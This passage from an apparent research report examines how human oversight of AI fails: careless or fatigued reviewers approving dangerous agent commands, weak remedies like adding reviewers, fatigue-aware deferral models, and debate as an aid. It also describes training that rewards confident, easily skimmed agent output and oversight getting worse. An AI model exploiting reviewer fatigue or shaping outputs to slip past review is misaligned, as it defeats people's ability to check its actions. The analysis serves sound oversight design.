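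A second test on real response times found a larger benefit. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used choices that 42 people made between gambles with food prizes. Their model received 16 example choices from people who weren't in its training data and then predicted further choices. Its accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them. With only four example choices, the gain was smaller (60.5% compared with 58.1%).

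Both experiments used short, simple options that people could take in almost at once. The results are good evidence that response times can carry information about preferences, but not that they do so when a rater has to read two long answers.

### Where raters look

Records of what people read may be more useful than their total response time. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to question AI models about topics of their own choosing and to say which answers they preferred. Software tracked the workers' mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Some people read steadily to the end, some went back over earlier text, and some barely read the answers.

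The researchers tried to predict which of two side-by-side answers people preferred in 695 conversations. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time. Adding reading data, which included mouse and eye movements, raised this to 64%, but that figure may be too high because the researchers used the whole dataset, including the test cases, to choose which features to keep. Mouse movements helped more than eye movements, mainly on long answers that people had to scroll through.

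This differs from using speed to measure the strength of a preference. The model can use whether someone read one answer to the end and abandoned the other, which can't be seen from total time alone. The same records could also show that a rater hadn't reached the part where the two answers differed.

### What to remove before using the times

The choice of raters can matter more than any small gain from using response times. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from data on harmful AI outputs, which changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the new verdicts were better, since some of the inconsistent raters may have been thinking carefully about difficult cases.

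*Users as Annotators* (2025) takes a related approach, estimating how attentive each user is and filtering their preference labels before training. Developers can also use raters' own judgments of how strong their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favored the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Labels of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons labeled "much better".

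Discarding labels only because they were fast would remove many of the labels that make response times useful. Under the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, discarding choices made in less than 0.3 time units would remove about 33% of attentive choices with a preference strength of 2, but only 14% of choices between equally good answers. Planted checks and repeated comparisons avoid this problem.

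A developer should also separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading and answering other questions. For example, raters could click a button when they finish reading, as in Koriat and Adiv's experiment, and then make their choice before explaining it. This would still miss decisions that people make while reading, and with long answers, many people probably know which one they prefer before they reach the end.

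Response times are most likely to improve training when the items are short, most raters are attentive and many preferences are strong. The developer should compare times only between items of similar length labeled by the same rater. They can then train one reward model with the real times and another with the same times shuffled. If the two models perform equally well, the times aren't helping, and the money would be better spent on a second label for some comparisons.

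## How should an oversight pipeline use quick judgments?

In an oversight pipeline, software usually checks an AI system's actions and outputs, people approve or label some of them, and other people or programs then act on those judgments. The harm from a careless judgment and the chance that more data will correct it both depend on where the judgment enters the pipeline.

### From automated checks to release

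1. Automated checks let plainly safe actions through and block forbidden ones. Developers may tune these checks on people's past decisions, so careless approvals can teach the software to accept harmful actions. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A larger set of such decisions would contain the same share of wrong approvals.
2. The system selects items for people to judge. A click on "don't ask again" takes future requests out of the queue, and so does a program that stops asking about commands people always approve. More data can't correct a careless approval here, because nobody sees those commands anymore.
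3. A person judges the item. If the judgment releases an action, it takes effect at once, and later careful judgments can't bring back a deleted database.
4. The system combines judgments when several people have labeled the same item. Random errors shrink as the number of labels grows, but errors from a shared shortcut don't.
5. An auditor rechecks a sample of past decisions. Suppose 4% of approvals were wrong and the auditor notices only half of the errors. The audit will report an error rate of about 2%, and a larger sample will only make that figure look more precise. If the auditor also catches half of a set of equally difficult planted errors, the supervisor can double the reported rate.
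6. The organization uses the results to train a model or to decide whether to release it. Training on many labels averages out random errors, but the model learns any bias the raters share.

Careless reviewing can make a release decision look much safer than it is. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts of a model's work and find nothing harmful. If they notice every harmful transcript, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all transcripts are harmful. If they notice only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the true share could be as high as 7.3%. Reading about 2,200 transcripts would bring that figure back down to 1%, but only if reviewers are equally likely to notice every kind of harm, because a larger sample doesn't help them find a kind they always miss.

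In training, the damage may also grow over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired overseer who accepts any fluent rationale. If developers count such approvals as successes, training rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even less careful. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should check approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before training on them.

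### Why adding reviewers is a weak remedy

If each of $n$ reviewers catches a share $c$ of the bad items, their misses are independent, and any one of them can block an item, together they catch

$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

The table applies this to the overall catch rate of Anthropic's testers (13.6%), to their rate after 50 or more prompts (about 5%), and to an attentive reviewer who catches 80%.

| Each reviewer catches | Three catch, if any one can block | Three catch, if two must agree to block | Reviewers needed to catch 80% |
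|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 35.5% | 5.0% | About 11 |
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% | About 31 |
| 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 1 |

Three inattentive reviewers deciding by majority vote catch fewer bad items than one of them would alone, because two of them rarely notice the same bad item. Letting any one reviewer block an item avoids this but adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently blocks 5% of harmless items, the three together will block 14.3%.

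Independent misses are also the most favorable realistic case. If all three reviewers miss the same items, as they may when a command looks familiar, they catch no more than one reviewer would.

The extra work may cancel the rest of the gain. Reviewing every item three times instead of once triples each person's queue. If the longer queue lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 13.6% to 5%, three reviewers together will catch 14.3%, barely more than one reviewer caught before.

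Adding an inattentive person to a good automated check achieves little. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the tester rejected would have raised that to 89.6%.

Improving the prompt can be a better use of time than adding a second reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people caught 45% of unsafe requests with a short description and 76% when the prompt stated the consequence, but they took twice as long. Two reviewers using the short description would also take twice as long in total, and they would catch only about 70% if their errors were independent. The study was small, so the difference between 70% and 76% is uncertain, but two reviewers would catch fewer than 70% if they tended to miss the same requests.

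### How many items should people see?

When many agents work at once, they can produce requests faster than people can handle them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways such systems fail. If people receive fewer requests, they can give each one more attention, but more actions go unchecked.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this tradeoff for coding agents. A guard, made up of fixed rules and an AI model, gave each of 125 proposed actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

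$$r(\ell)=\max\left(0.2,\; 1-0.02\times\max(0,\ell-C)\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With $C=25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th review onward.

| Reviews before tiring ($C$) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
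|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

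The 64% to 72% range is no guide for ordinary work, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. If only 2% of actions were harmful and the guard could rank them reasonably well, the best share would probably be much lower.

In this model, an extra request does harm only by pushing other requests later, when the reviewer is more tired. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, the extra low-risk ones would come at the end, and sending everything would never let more danger through than sending less. Approval prompts can't wait to be sorted because agents need answers as they work, but an auditor reviewing past actions can sort them and should start with the riskiest.

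### Deferring to people who get tired

In learning to defer, a program decides for each item whether to answer it or pass it to a person. Most versions assume that the person's accuracy never changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead simulate a person who warms up briefly and then tires. After the warm-up, the person's accuracy following $\rho$ reviews is

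$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-m)}},$$

where accuracy falls from near $w_{\text{peak}}$ toward $w_{\text{base}}$, $m$ is the point halfway through the decline, and $k$ sets how steep it is. Only items that the program passes to the person add to $\rho$. The program learns by trial and error when to use the person, within limits on how often it may do so.

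If we take the middle of the ranges that Zhang and colleagues used to simulate photo sorting, the person is 88% accurate after 35 reviews, 68% after 75 and 47% after 115. The AI alone was 65% accurate, so on an average photo the program should stop asking the person after about 78 reviews. Their method, which accounts for fatigue, beat methods that ignore it, no matter how often the program asked the person. But the simulation guaranteed that a tired person would be less accurate than the AI, and the person could not recover during a session.

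Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a program that learns from a person's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. Their results also show why passing attention checks doesn't guarantee steady work. In a dataset of simple photo labels, they found nine people who had passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

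Mou and colleagues trained their program on accuracy curves from three real annotators. The combined accuracy of person and program was 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than with a method that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when each person's accuracy usually declined. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when a person's accuracy departed from its usual pattern.

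Both methods would be hard to apply directly to oversight. The program needs data on whether the person's recent answers were right, which oversight rarely provides except through planted checks. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, it would take about 345 items to collect ten known results, far too many to reveal a lapse that began half an hour ago. Mou and colleagues also point out that a program that rarely consults someone can't detect when that person has recovered, and they suggest sending an occasional item to find out.

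Giving a tired person's work to an AI also reduces human oversight, and the AI may share the blind spots of the agent it is checking. An oversight program could use the same signals to send work to a rested colleague, or to hold risky requests until the reviewer has had a break.

### Handling one fast judgment

A supervisor can handle a fast judgment in four steps:

1. Rule out impossible times. If the answer came sooner than the reviewer could have read the new words and any necessary evidence outside the prompt, treat the item as unreviewed, unless the reviewer had already seen the material, for example by watching the agent work.
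2. Compare the time with the reviewer's own pace on similar items. If the pace is normal for them, the speed adds little suspicion, unless they are this fast on everything.
3. Look at the reviewer's recent planted checks, including harmless ones.
4. Accept the judgment, repeat the item or send it to a second reviewer, depending on how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost. Repeating works for preference labels. For an irreversible action, the system should hold the action and ask a second reviewer, who shouldn't see the first answer.

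Suppose an agent asks to change a setting in a customer database. The prompt has 40 words and fully describes the effect, but only eight are new to the reviewer. The reviewer approves after 2.4 seconds. Eight words take about 1.6 seconds to read at 200 milliseconds each, so the reviewer could have read them. The approval was still faster than the 4 seconds this reviewer usually takes on similar requests. They passed their most recent planted check, 20 requests ago. Under the assumptions of the earlier probability example, there is a 12% chance that the approval was careless. If the reviewer had failed the check, the chance would be 83%.

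Suppose also that 2% of such requests are harmful. An attentive reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, while a careless reviewer approves everything. The chance that an approved request is harmful is then:

| Planted check | Approval was careless | Approved request is harmful | Second reviews needed to stop one harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 12% | 0.6% | About 200 |
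| Failed | 83% | 1.7% | About 70 |

The last column is based on the second reviewer catching 80% of the harmful requests that the first one approved. If a second review costs $1 of someone's time, it is worth doing after a passed check when a harmful change would cost more than about $200, and after a failed check when it would cost more than about $70.

A bad change to a live customer database could easily cost thousands of dollars, so the supervisor should get a second review whether or not the reviewer passed the check. If the database is a disposable copy for testing, the supervisor can accept the approval either way. The suspicion of carelessness changes the decision only when the possible loss is between about $70 and $200. A sensible rule would therefore depend mainly on the stakes and use response time and planted checks for the cases in between.

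A second reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove that the first was careless. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, each labeling the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer judged 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe. Two attentive people could also disagree because their attitudes to risk differ.

The supervisor should also recheck a random sample of slower judgments. Otherwise, people who stall before clicking will go undetected, and the supervisor won't be able to tell whether fast judgments are worse.

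### Monitoring reviewers over time

Mitchell and colleagues propose several signals that oversight is getting worse. Each one also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Possible sign of fading attention | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise for more complex work | The reviewer has become more skilled |
| Disagreement with the agent | Falls over time or as the work gets more complex | The agent has improved |
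| Requests for more evidence | Don't increase when the stakes rise | The prompt already contains what the reviewer needs |
| Planted errors | The reviewer misses them | The errors are too hard to notice |
| The agent's writing style | Becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | Developers updated the agent |

Tracking requests for evidence and changes in the agent's style are new proposals, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them.

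Close monitoring can harm the people it covers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Mou and colleagues raise the same concern about records of a person's correct and incorrect answers, and say organizations should use them only to decide who handles each case.

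The objection is also practical, because reviewers who fear penalties may stall or reject too much. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to hide a lapse.

A company could go further and keep only team averages. That would protect individuals and still show whether attention falls during a shift, but it wouldn't show that one reviewer had stopped reading. A reasonable compromise might be to keep individual results from planted checks briefly and report response times only for the team. No study cited here has tested whether reviewers would trust this arrangement.

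### Does AI help people pay attention?

Debate might help, because the judge has to read both sides before deciding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unfamiliar scientific and technological claims. Some participants chose between two statements, for example about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They then read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. Others talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

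| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

Nearly five times as many judges switched to the right answer as to the wrong one. If they had ignored the debate and switched at random, they would have moved in both directions at similar rates, so many judges must have used what they read. With a single adviser, people became more confident but not more accurate.

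Carro and colleagues didn't set out to study careless judges. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished quickly, and they compared accuracy with stated confidence rather than judging time. If a fifth of judges in real use ignored the debate and kept their original answers, the average gain would fall from 16 percentage points to 13.

After a debate, confidence helped identify correct judgments. In a pooled sample, 75.0% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgments. But only 27.6% of judgments reached that confidence. The single adviser's effect on confidence suggests that filtering by confidence could fail when people hear only one side.

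Carro and colleagues also combined the separate judgments of three people by majority vote. The majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate. About 59% of individual judgments in the experiments they drew on were correct, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63% by voting. The gain is small because each judge is only slightly better than chance. Discussing the question in groups after the debate didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

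AI assistance can also encourage people to defer to the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with a stronger single adviser and became less accurate as a result. A supervisor could check for this by planting wrong recommendations or by using a commit-first design on a random sample of items.

Other work moves toward replacing human judges with AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims were 70.1% accurate, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses AI judges to produce training labels from debates because human supervision is scarce. AI judges don't get bored, but their accuracy doesn't show whether AI assistance makes people more attentive. To find that out,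 researchers would need to measure how long human judges spend on each argument and whether they notice planted errors in it.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. According to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

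- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system.

According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

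These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. The date is August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A coding agent that runs a developer's tests would usually fall outside both groups.

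Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate. A company could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them a working stop button, and the overseers might still approve each output in two seconds. The company could use planted checks to show that its oversight is effective in practice.
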